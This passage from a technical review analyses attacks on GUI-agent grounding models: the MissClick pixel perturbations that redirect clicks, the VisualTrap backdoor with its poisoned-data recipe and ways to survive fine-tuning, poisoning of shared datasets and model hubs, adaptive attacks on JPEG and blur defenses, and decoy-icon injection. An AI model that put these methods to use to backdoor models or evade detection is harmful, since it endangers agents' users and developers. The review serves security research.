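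Icons were again easier to redirect than text, but on UGround the gap was narrower under MissClick than under the string objective. MissClick redirected 65.0% of clicks when the instruction was about an icon and 61.1% when it was about text. The weaker string objective redirected 22.5% and 11.0%, which had made text look fairly safe.

Clicks missed less often on mobile screens (about 64% on both models) than on desktop and web screens (78% to 85%). Zhao and colleagues had attributed a similar result to the simplicity of mobile interfaces. Element size is another possible explanation. The median element that Ran and Zhao picked as a target covers 1.40% of the screen on mobile, 0.73% on desktop and 0.39% on the web. If the correct elements differ in the same way, a click on a phone has to move farther to miss.

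### The digit the model writes first

The per-digit results also show how much teacher forcing can overstate an attack's success. On OS-Atlas, the target's hundreds digit was the most probable in 96.1% of positions under teacher forcing, but the model produced it only 58.0% of the time when it generated freely. On UGround the figures were 90.0% and 76.6%. The optimization therefore came closer to its own objective on OS-Atlas but redirected fewer clicks there than on UGround.

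The box format probably accounts for much of this. Under teacher forcing, the model already has the target's left edge when it predicts the right edge, so it would put the two close together with or without an altered screenshot. In free generation, the altered screenshot has to produce the first digit without that help. If that digit is wrong, the model will tend to complete a box around some other element, which fits the failures far from the target. A point has fewer later digits that depend on the first one.

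None of the four objectives gives extra weight to the first digit the model writes, and all hundreds digits count the same wherever they appear in the answer. Work on robots suggests the order could matter. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacked a type of control model that refines each movement over ten steps, using a small printed patch in view of the robot's wrist camera. Disrupting only the first step made the robot fail 99.8% of simulated tasks, compared with 77.5% when the patch was optimized against the first three steps together. An early error carried through the later steps, and the gradients of different steps partly canceled each other. A language model that writes digits is a very different system, and making a robot fail is easier than steering it. Still, the gap between the two kinds of generation on OS-Atlas suggests that an attack with this budget could exceed 44.86%.

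### Smaller budgets

The researchers repeated the attacks with smaller perturbation budgets on fixed subsets of 300 tasks, again counting only the tasks that the model got right without an attack.

| Attack | Model | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed clicks, MissClick | OS-Atlas | 54.62% | 69.88% | 75.90% |
| Missed clicks, MissClick | UGround | 54.34% | 64.53% | 74.72% |
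| Redirected clicks, MissClick | OS-Atlas | 24.91% | 40.15% | 46.47% |
| Redirected clicks, MissClick | UGround | 34.67% | 55.84% | 66.06% |
| Redirected clicks, coordinate string | OS-Atlas | 3.72% | 11.52% | 13.75% |
| Redirected clicks, coordinate string | UGround | 5.47% | 11.68% | 17.15% |

MissClick redirected more clicks with a budget of 4 than the string objective did with a budget of 16. This is strong evidence that a budget of 16 was not too small to steer a click, at least for these two models and for targets of ordinary size.

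Tightening the budget from 16 to 4 reduced missed clicks by about 28% and redirected clicks by almost half, in relative terms.

Ran and Zhao show altered screenshots at all three budgets but do not test whether people notice the changes. Screenshots have large areas of flat color, where faint noise is probably easier to see than in a photograph. This matters much less when the agent runs unattended than when a person is watching the screen.

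### What the attacker needs

Like the coordinate-string attack, MissClick requires white-box access to the whole model, knowledge of the user's instruction, and a new perturbation for each screenshot. The attack that causes missed clicks also uses the location of the correct element.

The perturbation also covers the whole screenshot. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, say this kind of control is often unrealistic because it requires an administrator's or developer's power over the site. An ordinary user lacks this power and doesn't know what the agent's owner has asked for. The WebMirage attack by Han and colleagues uses only a small part of the page.

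Someone who controls the whole screen may have simpler options than a pixel attack, such as swapping two buttons. The MissClick results are therefore better read as a measurement of how fragile these models are than as evidence of a likely attack on users.

The experiments also cover only single clicks. No agent carried out a task, so the results can't show how often a redirected click would have had consequences, or whether the agent would have seen the wrong page in the next screenshot and gone back. The targets were randomly chosen elements, many of them presumably harmless to click.

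Both models have about seven billion parameters and write coordinates one digit at a time. Ran and Zhao did not attack the 72-billion-parameter version of UGround, which scores 89.4% on the original ScreenSpot compared with 86.3% for the 7B version, according to *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024). Attacking a model that writes 450 as a single token would require a different loss, since there would be no separate digits to weight, though an attacker could still average over whole numbers.

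### Weak transfer between close relatives

Ran and Zhao also tested whether MissClick transfers between OS-Atlas and UGround.

| Optimized on | Tested on | Missed clicks, MissClick | Missed clicks, embedding attack | Redirected clicks, MissClick | Redirected clicks, coordinate string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | UGround | 17.01% | 14.16% | 3.37% | 1.75% |
| UGround | OS-Atlas | 38.56% | 54.72% | 8.71% | 4.16% |

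Redirection almost disappeared when the attacks were transferred between models. Missed clicks transferred better, but from UGround to OS-Atlas the older embedding attack did better than MissClick. The reason may be that the embedding attack damages visual features both models inherited from Qwen2-VL, while MissClick exploits how one particular model turns those features into digits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding attack had no such advantage from OS-Atlas to UGround.

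Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer between unrelated models may be weaker still. Their attack, Chameleon, alters one uploaded image so that the agent issues a command to open the attacker's web address, and they counted a success only if the command matched exactly. In one test, images optimized on Qwen2-VL-7B worked on OS-Atlas 14.11% of the time, and transfer in the other direction succeeded 19.17% of the time. The rate was zero in both directions between any of the Qwen-based models and LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has a different architecture and training data.

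Chameleon used a budget of 32 and had a different goal, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with MissClick's. But neither study gives much reason to think that an image optimized on a small open model would redirect the clicks of a closed one. Optimizing an image on several models at once might still work better.

### JPEG compression and blur

Finally, Ran and Zhao applied two ordinary image operations, JPEG compression and a light Gaussian blur, to the altered screenshots before giving them to the model. The compression, at quality 75, discards some fine detail. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it.

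| Model | Processing | Clean accuracy | Missed clicks | Redirected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas | Blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround | None | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround | JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround | Blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Clean accuracy covers all 1,272 tasks, while the attack columns cover only those the model got right on the unprocessed screenshot. The attack did not cause all of the remaining missed clicks. JPEG compression lowered OS-Atlas's clean accuracy by 4.95 points, so at least 5.9% of the tasks it had got right would fail after compression even without an attack. These failures could account for close to a third of the 19.61% of clicks that still miss.

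Random noise has a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues added noise of up to 8 out of 255 to uploaded images on a copy of the social network RedNote, Chameleon's success rate on OS-Atlas fell from 26.42% to 1.09%. They found that the noise visibly degraded the pictures, which a photo-sharing site might not accept.

Both studies tested these seemingly effective, easy-to-apply defenses only against attackers who didn't know about them when preparing their images. Processing easily spoils a perturbation tuned to exact pixel values unless the perturbation was designed to survive it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard" and that such a test is useful only as a sanity check. Ran and Zhao likewise state that their results don't establish robustness against an attack optimized through the processing step.

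An attacker designs an adaptive attack after learning exactly how the defense works. Blur is a fixed weighted average, so the attacker can add it as a first layer of the model and compute the gradient through it as usual. JPEG is harder to handle because it rounds numbers, and rounding gives no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a simple method that applies the real compression when computing the model's output, then calculates the gradient as if the compression had changed nothing. For random defenses, such as added noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions.

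The paper used these methods on five image-processing defenses for classifiers, including JPEG. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% under earlier attacks, but the adaptive attack reduced accuracy to zero. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) recounts how one group found that JPEG at quality 75 made classifiers more robust, and how another then greatly weakened the protection by replacing JPEG with a smooth approximation during the attack. In prompt injection research, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise criticizes academic evaluations for relying on attacks that don't adapt to the defense.

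An adaptive version of MissClick would probably recover much of the attack success lost to JPEG compression and blur, but not necessarily all of it. Redirecting a click requires several correct digits, which is harder than changing a label. Blur also removes fine patterns even if the attacker plans for it, so the perturbation would have to use coarser patterns within the same budget.

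## VisualTrap: a grounding model trained to click on a hidden trigger

MissClick searches for an image that misleads a finished model. An attacker can also interfere during training by planting a backdoor, a behavior hidden in the model's weights that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave grounding models a backdoor that makes them click on a small patch of noise whenever the screen contains one, whatever element the instruction names.

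### Building a poisoned example

Each example in a grounding dataset has a screenshot, a description of an element and the element's coordinates. Suppose one example pairs a shopping page with "the search box" and the point (450, 120). The attacker pastes a square of random noise at a random position, say (812, 640), and changes the coordinates to that position, but leaves the description unchanged. The default square is 20 by 20 pixels, about 0.03% of a 1440 by 900 screen.

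The model then trains on clean and poisoned examples together, minimizing the sum of two averages:

L = − mean log P(c | s, d) − mean log P(c′ | s ⊕ δ, d)

The first term covers the clean examples, with screenshot s, description d and correct coordinates c. The second covers the poisoned examples, where δ is the patch and c′ is its position. The descriptions and positions vary across the poisoned examples, and only the patch predicts the answer, so the model learns to ignore the description when the patch is present. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4 to vary the wording of the instructions and the answer format, to keep the model from associating the trigger with one phrasing.

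The attacker doesn't need to know the later task, because the backdoor acts when the agent turns a description into a position on the screen. An agent that books flights and one that tests websites both have to do this. The agent can correctly plan to decline cookies and still click the trigger patch.

### How reliably the model clicks the patch

Ye and colleagues trained on 65,487 grounding examples from SeeClick's web and mobile data, and by default poisoned 10% of them (6,551). They tested on ScreenSpot and counted an attack as successful if the model's output matched the position of the patch. Models without the backdoor matched it in 0.7% to 3.3% of cases. The results in the table are for an attacker who trained the whole model on poisoned data.

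| Model | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Success, mobile | Success, desktop | Success, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.0% | 71.6% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.0% | 78.7% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.5% | 82.0% | 96.8% | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 41.4% | 55.2% | 52.1% | 73.1% |

The training data contained no desktop screens, yet the backdoor worked there as well as on mobile. It was least effective on LLaVA-NeXT, probably because that model was poor at locating things in general. The backdoor relies on the model's grounding skill, so better grounding models may well be easier to redirect this way.

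Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, so a developer who tests a downloaded model on ordinary screenshots would see nothing wrong. Such tests can expose cruder backdoors. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) reports that AddSent, an older backdoor method, lowered an OS-Atlas agent's share of correct actions on clean inputs from 75.8% to 61.1%.

When the attacker trained only the vision encoder, the attack still succeeded nearly 90% of the time with 5% of the examples poisoned instead of 10%. Larger patches worked better but are easier to see. Noise strength hardly mattered for backdoors in the encoder. Ye and colleagues describe their stealthiest triggers as invisible to the human eye, but they show pictures rather than testing whether people notice them.

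### Direct use and clean fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues consider two ways the poisoned model could end up in an agent. A developer may pair it directly with a separate planner, or fine-tune it on clean task data to build an end-to-end agent, which uses a single model. They tested the first with GPT-4o as the planner on OmniACT, a set of web and desktop tasks. For the second, they fine-tuned the models on AITW (Android phones) and Mind2Web (websites). They then pasted the patch onto a randomly chosen element in each test screenshot.

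| Agent and test | 2B, whole model poisoned | 2B, language part only | 7B, whole model poisoned | 7B, language part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, AITW shopping | 72.5% | 16.8% | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned, AITW app installation | 75.0% | 8.8% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuned, Mind2Web (three subsets) | 90.9–94.0% | 14.3–53.0% | 97.0–98.4% | 79.1–82.9% |
| With GPT-4o planner, OmniACT web | 82.2% | 37.6% | 87.5% | 56.6% |
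| With GPT-4o planner, OmniACT desktop | 39.0% | 20.3% | 41.6% | 24.1% |

The percentages are attack success rates for Qwen2-VL. Poisoning the whole model lowered the fine-tuned agents' success on clean steps by at most 2.5 points, but these agents were already weak. On Mind2Web, even the 7B agent without a backdoor got only 33% to 40% of steps right.

OmniACT's desktop tasks were the exception, with success around 40%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the much higher resolution of OmniACT's desktop screenshots, which the model shrinks, along with the patch, before reading them. The results on ScreenSpot rule out the desktop itself as the reason. The attack still worked when they scaled screenshots by factors between 0.5 and 2.

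### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning on clean examples doesn't penalize the model for clicking on the patch, because the patch never appears in them. It removes the backdoor only if it happens to change the weights that detect the patch. The agents in these tests used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that training all the weights might remove the backdoor.

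VisualTrap tests one defense, further training on clean grounding data. When the backdoor was only in the language part of the model, clean data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the attack's success rate from about 80% to 40%. When the backdoor was in the vision encoder, even 50% had little effect.

Later backdoors were similarly durable. In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained phone agents to react to particular app icons in notifications. Clean fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate from 90.19% to 86.42%. Two other standard defenses, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, lowered it only to 88.87% and 89.20%, respectively.

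Attackers can also make a backdoor in a robot-control model more likely to survive fine-tuning by choosing where in the network to place it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) placed one only in the parts of the model that change little during fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor still succeeded 95.3% of the time on a simulated benchmark, compared with 31.7% for an earlier backdoor.

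### What the attacker needs at the time of the attack

The white-box setup that Ran and Zhao assume differs from this one at nearly every point.

| | MissClick | VisualTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights and gradients | Some of the training data, or a model that others download |
| Control of the screen | The whole screenshot | One small patch |
| Limit on the change | 16 out of 255 for any pixel value | None |
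| User's instruction | The attacker must know it | Irrelevant |
| Work per screenshot | A new optimization | Pasting the patch |

Ye and colleagues suggest hiding the patch in a product picture, an avatar or a video thumbnail. The agent clicks on the patch itself, so a seller who hides it in a thumbnail might get the agent to open their product page, but can't make it press the "Buy" button elsewhere on the page. In the paper's main example, an agent searching eBay for a MacBook accepts all cookies because the patch is on the "Accept All" button. Only someone who controls the page, or can draw over it, could put a patch there. If the patch is still visible in the next screenshot, the agent will probably click it again, which could leave the agent stuck and make the problem obvious.

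Two other designs separate the trigger from the place where the click lands. In AgentRAE, the attacker sends the victim a message, and the app's icon in the notification sets off an action the attacker has chosen. If that action is a click, it goes to coordinates fixed during training, so the attacker needs no access to the page but has to guess in advance what will be at that point. Accidental triggering also makes the attack less discreet. When every supported action has its own trigger icon, harmless notifications set off one of the attacker's actions 11% to 25% of the time.

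*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose any element on the page. It trains a grounding model together with a generator that takes an image and a description of the attacker's element and adds a faint pattern to the whole image. On web screens, this redirected 25.7% to 34.7% of clicks, depending on the model. Ordinary projected gradient descent without a backdoor redirected 3.7% to 5.0% on the two models compared. However, its perturbation budget was only 8, and MissClick suggests that a better objective would have redirected more clicks.

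The pattern survived JPEG compression far better than MissClick's did. In one test on photographs, compression lowered the attack's success from 66.9% to 58.3% and the model's clean accuracy from 89.5% to 75.0%. Blurring filters and storing the weights at lower precision barely affected the attack, probably because the model has learned to respond to the pattern, so the attack doesn't depend on exact pixel values. But the attacker must control both the training and the whole image.

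### Poison in shared datasets

Many grounding models train on the same few datasets. *V2P* (2025) reuses the mix that GUI-Actor's developers compiled, including 8 million elements from UGround's web data. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026) trains on OS-Atlas, which has over 13.58 million elements, and five other datasets. *OmegaUse* (2026) combines six datasets, including SeeClick, UGround and OS-Atlas. Poisoned data in one of these datasets could therefore affect several agents.

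Getting enough poisoned data into the training set is harder, since five percent of OS-Atlas would be about 680,000 elements. A smaller share may suffice, since attack success fell by only about 5 points when Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of their data. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the share or the absolute number matters, so it's unclear whether a few thousand poisoned examples would still work among millions of clean ones.

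An attacker who only owns websites has a worse chance of poisoning the training data. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) describes a dataset built from a public web crawl, with at most 50 pages per domain and one element per page, so a single site could contribute at most 50 examples. This limit doesn't apply to someone who edits a published dataset or works for the company that trains the model.

Data cleaning may catch some poisoned examples, because they are also mislabeled. The developers of OmegaUse found substantial noise in nearly 40% of raw examples and had people inspect and correct the data. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) compares each label with the prediction of a separate large model and keeps only about half of UGround. If that model were clean, it would probably click the real search box, so an example labeled with the position of the patch would be rejected.

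Other pipelines might let poisoned examples through. In *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025), the first filter keeps examples that a model gets wrong, on the theory that these are hard. That filter would favor poisoned examples, leaving only the second filter, which checks whether the description and box match, to remove them. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) first trains a model on raw open data and then uses model feedback to clean the labels. If the model has already learned the backdoor, its predictions will match the poisoned labels.

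### A poisoned model on a public hub

An attacker who publishes a finished model avoids these problems because they choose the training data themselves. AgentRAE, IAG and *SlowBA* (2026), a backdoor that makes agents slow instead of inaccurate, all consider this approach.

People do download models from impostors. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI release among the top trending repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The page showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The repository contained a script that installed password-stealing malware, which is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights. But an attacker who can get people to run a malicious script can presumably get them to download a malicious model.

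Comparing a download with the official weights would expose a tampered copy of a known model, but it wouldn't help with a new grounding model, whose weights should differ from the base model's even without tampering.

### Removing or detecting the backdoor

Ye and colleagues propose filtering screenshots for suspicious patches and monitoring the agent for odd clicks, but test neither. Monitoring looks difficult if the attacker's action makes sense on the current screen. *AdapAction* is a backdoor designed to choose such actions. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *IDEA* that a defense based on a language model caught only 38% of them while flagging 28% of clean steps.

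One approach is to repair the weights. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a method that finds and removes the directions in a model's internal representation that carry the backdoor. This cut the attack success rate to 0% in a verification experiment on general vision-language models. The method also applies when the attacker has trained the vision encoder, the case in which VisualTrap is most persistent.

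Kou and colleagues instead check each step before the agent acts. Their method, IDEA, first compares the model's internal state with its state on clean steps and lets about 95% of clean steps through. For the rest, it runs two tests:

- It swaps the instruction for others that name different visible elements. This should change a healthy model's internal state a great deal, but a triggered model's much less.
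- It blurs candidate regions of the screen one at a time. If the state jumps when one region disappears, that region may contain the trigger.

Either result can raise an alarm, and a person then decides what to do.

One of the backdoors built to test the detector IDEA uses VisualTrap's method, but its trigger is a 128-pixel icon instead of noise. The poisoned Qwen2.5-VL-3B clicked inside the icon on 997 of 1,000 test screens, which independently supports the finding that this behavior is easy to implant. With a target of at most 1% false alarms, IDEA caught 96.2% of the successful attacks, compared with 53.2% for a simple check of how unusual the model's internal state was. On OS-Atlas-Base-7B, the rates were 88.3% and 30.1%.

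The check adds only about 0.03 seconds to most steps, but it needs the model's weights and several hundred clean examples. Its measured false alarm rate is 0.8% per step, so about a third of harmless 50-step tasks would trigger at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent.

Swapping the instruction alone caught 96.5% of attacks using this backdoor, while blurring regions alone caught 43.5%. An attacker could therefore try to evade the instruction test by training the model to keep following changed instructions even when the trigger is present. Kou and colleagues trained one backdoor this way, using a faint pattern over the whole screen as the trigger. The instruction test alone caught only 17.8% of those attacks, but the two tests together still caught 89.8%. They didn't try the same training with a small patch.

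## Harmless-looking icons that draw the click

Semantic UI element injection, an attack published in April 2026, works without the model's gradients, which MissClick needs, or influence over its training, which VisualTrap needs. The attacker pastes ordinary interface icons, such as a back arrow or a magnifying glass, onto the screenshot and leaves the correct element visible and unchanged. The model then sometimes clicks the wrong place.

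The icons are plain to see, unlike an invisible perturbation. The researchers chose this design because it doesn't require access to a commercial model's weights or rely on planted instructions, which safety training increasingly teaches models to ignore.

### How the attack chooses its icons

The attack runs three modules in a loop: an editor, an overlapper and a victim.

The editor is a language model that receives the user's instruction, the size of the screenshot and the position of the correct element. It proposes up to three icons at a time, each with a position and a brief description of its appearance, such as "ellipsis menu icon".

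For each proposal, the overlapper searches a large icon library using a model that gives related text and images similar embeddings. It then pastes the icon that best matches the description onto the screenshot.

The victim, the grounding model under test, receives the altered screenshot with the original instruction and returns a click. The editor then uses the click's location and each icon's similarity to the target to make its next proposal.

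This is a black-box attack because the loop uses only the victim's answers. But the attacker still has to know the instruction and the location of the correct element, as with MissClick. The editor also had an advantage, because the researchers had refined its instructions on 20 screenshots from their test pool and included icon descriptions and placements that had worked there.

### Two rules against cheating

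Without limits, the editor could cover the correct button or paste an exact copy of it elsewhere. We would learn little about grounding from these edits. A person couldn't tell which of two identical "Save" buttons was real either.

One rule limits how much an icon may overlap the target. The measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area shared by the icon and the target / total area the two cover

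The overlap between the icon and the target, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover, must stay below 0.10. This limit allows an icon the same size as the target to hide up to 18% of it. An icon more than ten times as large could hide the target completely, because the shared area would be less than a tenth of the total. The random icons used for comparison could not overlap the target at all, so partial covering may explain a little of the difference between the two kinds of icon.

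The other rule limits resemblance. The overlapper compares the embeddings of the icon and the target using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It rejects icons that score 0.60 or more. According to the researchers, models ignore icons that score below about 0.25. A useful decoy must therefore still look somewhat like the target.

The resemblance rule applies only if the target is an icon. For text labels, large images and wide bars, the editor can add a close imitation if the library has one.

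### Adding to the best overlay

The search lasts up to five rounds. In each round, the editor makes three separate proposals of up to three icons each, and the victim clicks once per proposal. The attack keeps the overlay that worked best, and the next round adds more icons to it.

Suppose the user wants to open a settings menu by clicking a gear icon at the top right. The first three proposals might all fail, but one might move the click from the middle of the gear to its edge. The attack would keep that proposal's icons and try three ways of adding to them. After five rounds, the victim has processed up to 15 altered screenshots, and the last ones may have as many as 15 extra icons.

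The researchers mainly counted a missed click as a success. Their stricter measure required a click on any of the pasted icons, which is still easier to achieve than redirecting the click to a single chosen element, as MissClick does.

### Results on 885 screenshots

The screenshots came from four public datasets and covered phones, desktops and websites. The researchers kept 885 on which two grounding models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, both clicked correctly. For each victim model, they then excluded the screenshots it got wrong without any added icons. The percentages below are the share of the remaining screenshots on which at least one try caused a missed click. The icons were optimized against UI-TARS, and the results in the random column use up to 15 icons per screenshot in total.

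| Model | Share of the 885 counted | Random icons | Optimized, one round | Optimized, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 7.58% | 12.99% | 32.99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.6% | 8.43% | 13.33% | 31.70% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 95.6% | 23.36% | 23.88% | 51.65% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 89.6% | 23.37% | 23.33% | 51.58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.2% | 82.00% | 58.59% | 86.87% |

Most of the missed clicks landed well away from the correct element. With icons optimized against the model being tested, the first missed click was a median of about 210 pixels from the center of the correct element for UI-TARS and 268 pixels for GUI-Owl.

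The highest rate, 86.87% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness. It was measured on only 99 screenshots, because the model got the other 786 wrong even without an added icon. Random icons achieved almost the same rate. The same model scored 88.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 in Kumar and colleagues' tests, so its 11% accuracy on the unmodified screenshots here suggests a problem with the set-up, perhaps in the prompt or the coordinate scale.

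### One success in fifteen tries

The researchers call their rates a conservative lower bound because they exclude screenshots that a model already gets wrong. That exclusion is sensible, but counting the best of 15 tries raises the rate. A model that missed 2.6% of the time on each of 15 independent tries would miss at least once on about a third of the screenshots.

The first try succeeds much less often, 6.21% of the time on UI-TARS and 11.07% on GUI-Owl, with icons optimized against each model. Three random icons, which is roughly one random try, caused misses 2.38% and 8.52% of the time. So the editor's first try beat random placement by about 4 points on UI-TARS and less than 3 on GUI-Owl.

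After five rounds the gap between random and optimized icons is far wider, but the comparison is less even because the researchers matched the two by number of icons, not number of tries. Fifteen random icons make about five tries of three icons each, while the optimized attack gets up to 15 tries. The optimized attack still led clearly when the researchers plotted success against the number of accepted icons instead of rounds, so extra tries can't explain the whole gap.

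They also report that a search with one proposal per round reaches 31.07% on UI-TARS, nearly as much as with three. But this may be the rate after 13 tries of the full search, not after five tries of a smaller one. The rates for one, two and three proposals rise in exactly the order in which the full search would make its tries, from 6.21% after the first to 32.99% after the last, and a running count over that search would produce the same pattern. If so, the result doesn't show that five tries are almost as good as 15.

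Some of the misses may be due to chance rather than the icons. GUI-Owl clicked correctly on all 885 unmodified screenshots in one run but on only 95.6% in another, so its answers seem to vary by chance, and chance misses add up over many tries. UI-TARS was almost perfectly consistent on clean screenshots, and random icons fooled it far less often than they fooled GUI-Owl. Showing each model the same clean screenshot 15 times would separate its ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the icons.

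The editor's memory of earlier tries helped only moderately. Without it, the five-round rate fell from 32.99% to 26.84% on UI-TARS and from 50.96% to 44.90% on GUI-Owl. Even without memory, the rate on GUI-Owl more than doubled between the first round and the fifth, which doesn't support the researchers' claim that the attack loses nearly all the benefit of later rounds if the editor can't remember what failed. Most of the rise across rounds seems to come from trying again on an increasingly cluttered screen.

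### Larger and commercial models

The researchers then showed the same icons, which had been optimized against UI-TARS, to ten more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only closed model in the test.

| Model | Random icons | Optimized, one round | Optimized, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.23% | 7.03% | 22.24% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 13.88% | 16.25% | 38.54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.46% | 9.11% | 25.47% |
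| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 8.94% | 13.48% | 30.95% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 13.81% | 14.29% | 37.58% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 14.15% | 18.92% | 48.65% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.33% | 24.55% | 56.46% |

Claude was the hardest to fool, but in more than a fifth of cases at least one altered screenshot still made it miss. On clean screenshots it clicked correctly about 98% of the time, compared with 45.2% in Kumar and colleagues' test on ScreenSpot-v2. The difference fits the suspicion that image size caused the earlier low score, since here the researchers shrank every screenshot to 1280 by 720 (or 720 by 1280 for phones) before sending it. The screenshots were also easier, because two smaller models had already got all of them right.

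In this set-up, Claude had to give a coordinate every time, was instructed not to ask for clarification, and had no room to reason first. An agent in real use could zoom in when several icons look similar, or ask the user. There are no results for newer closed models such as Claude Fable 5.

Among the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models, the largest was the most robust, but size did not reliably help the models trained specially for computer use. OpenCUA-32B did worse than the 7B version, and GUI-Owl-32B did only slightly better than its smaller version.

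EvoCUA-32B is built on Qwen3-VL and was the best open model on OSWorld, a benchmark of multi-step computer tasks. Yet the icons made it miss on 37.58% of screenshots, compared with 25.47% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers suspect that heavy training on interfaces teaches models to rely on local cues, such as an icon's shape, which decoys can exploit. That may be true of some models, but UI-Venus-1.5-8B is also a specialized model built on Qwen3-VL, and its miss rate is about the same as that of the general 8B model.

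The smaller specialist models GUI-Owl-7B and OpenCUA-7B are easier to fool than UI-TARS, perhaps because of differences in training or prompting. GUI-Owl and OpenCUA wrote out their reasoning before clicking, while UI-TARS gave only the action. The researchers also suggest compact vision encoders as a possible reason, but this seems unlikely because all three models derive from Qwen2.5-VL.

### Missing the target and hitting the decoy

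An attacker can't send the agent to a particular link just by making it miss its target. To measure how often the decoys drew the click, the researchers continued the search after the first missed click on a screenshot and recorded the result of every later try.

| Tested on | Icons | Screenshots with a miss | Later tries that missed | Later tries that hit a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | Random | 7.58% | 57.94% | 0.75% |
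| UI-TARS | Optimized on UI-TARS | 32.99% | 58.20% | 22.73% |
| UI-TARS | Optimized on GUI-Owl | 34.43% | 89.95% | 2.77% |
| GUI-Owl | Random | 23.36% | 35.42% | 0.45% |
| GUI-Owl | Optimized on GUI-Owl | 50.96% | 52.14% | 15.95% |
| GUI-Owl | Optimized on UI-TARS | 51.65% | 81.75% | 2.04% |

The researchers call transfer between models near-perfect, and the average rates of missed clicks support this. Icons optimized against GUI-Owl caused misses on UI-TARS slightly more often than icons optimized against UI-TARS itself. But similar averages don't show that the same screenshots fooled both models. They could also arise if optimizing against a particular model adds little to the editor's existing ability to create confusing layouts.

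Every open model tested is a Qwen model or derives from one, so Claude is the only test of transfer to an unrelated system. The icons also worked on Claude, but at a lower rate. This is still better evidence of transfer to a closed model than there is for the pixel attacks.

Decoy icons tuned to one model rarely drew clicks from another. On later tries, UI-TARS clicked a pasted icon 22.73% of the time when the icons were tuned to it, but only 2.77% when they were tuned to GUI-Owl. GUI-Owl's rate fell from 15.95% with icons tuned to it to 2.04% with icons tuned to UI-TARS. MissClick showed a similar split. An attacker can apparently make an unfamiliar model miss its target but not choose what it clicks instead.

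It isn't clear why the transferred icons caused so many later misses, more than 80% on both models. The researchers suggest that these icons disrupt the second model in general, and that the icon that attracted the first model's clicks doesn't especially attract the second's.

The later-try percentages cover only screenshots on which the model had already missed once, which selects the screens where it was easiest to confuse. Random icons rarely made UI-TARS miss, but after a first miss it missed on 57.94% of later tries, practically the same as with optimized icons, probably because of this selection. Repeated misses therefore can't show that a decoy keeps attracting clicks. Clicks on the decoy itself are better evidence, because random icons almost never drew any.

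Decoy clicks look less common across all screenshots. Only a third of the screenshots produced a first miss on UI-TARS, so a decoy rate of 22.73% on those corresponds to very roughly 7.5% of all tries. The same estimate gives about 8% for GUI-Owl and about 1% for transferred icons on either model.

### Who could put the icons there

The researchers pasted their icons onto saved images rather than live pages, so clicking one did nothing. They could also place the icons anywhere on the screen, near the target or far from it, whereas an advertiser or seller who controls one rectangle can place icons only inside it.

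The author of a page could add the icons to it, but only by guessing the agent's instruction. A malicious app on the same phone might reach further. *GhostEI-Bench*, a benchmark for phone agents, tests them against deceptive overlays and fake notifications. (An overlay that appears only after the screenshot works differently, by making the screenshot stale.)

The icons' surroundings also matter because real pages keep changing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The editor tunes its icons to one fixed screenshot, and a new recommendation or a longer headline could move the target away from the decoys. The attack might still cause missed clicks after such changes, since that effect transfers well between models, but clicks on a decoy seem less likely to persist.

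### Advertisements that imitate a button

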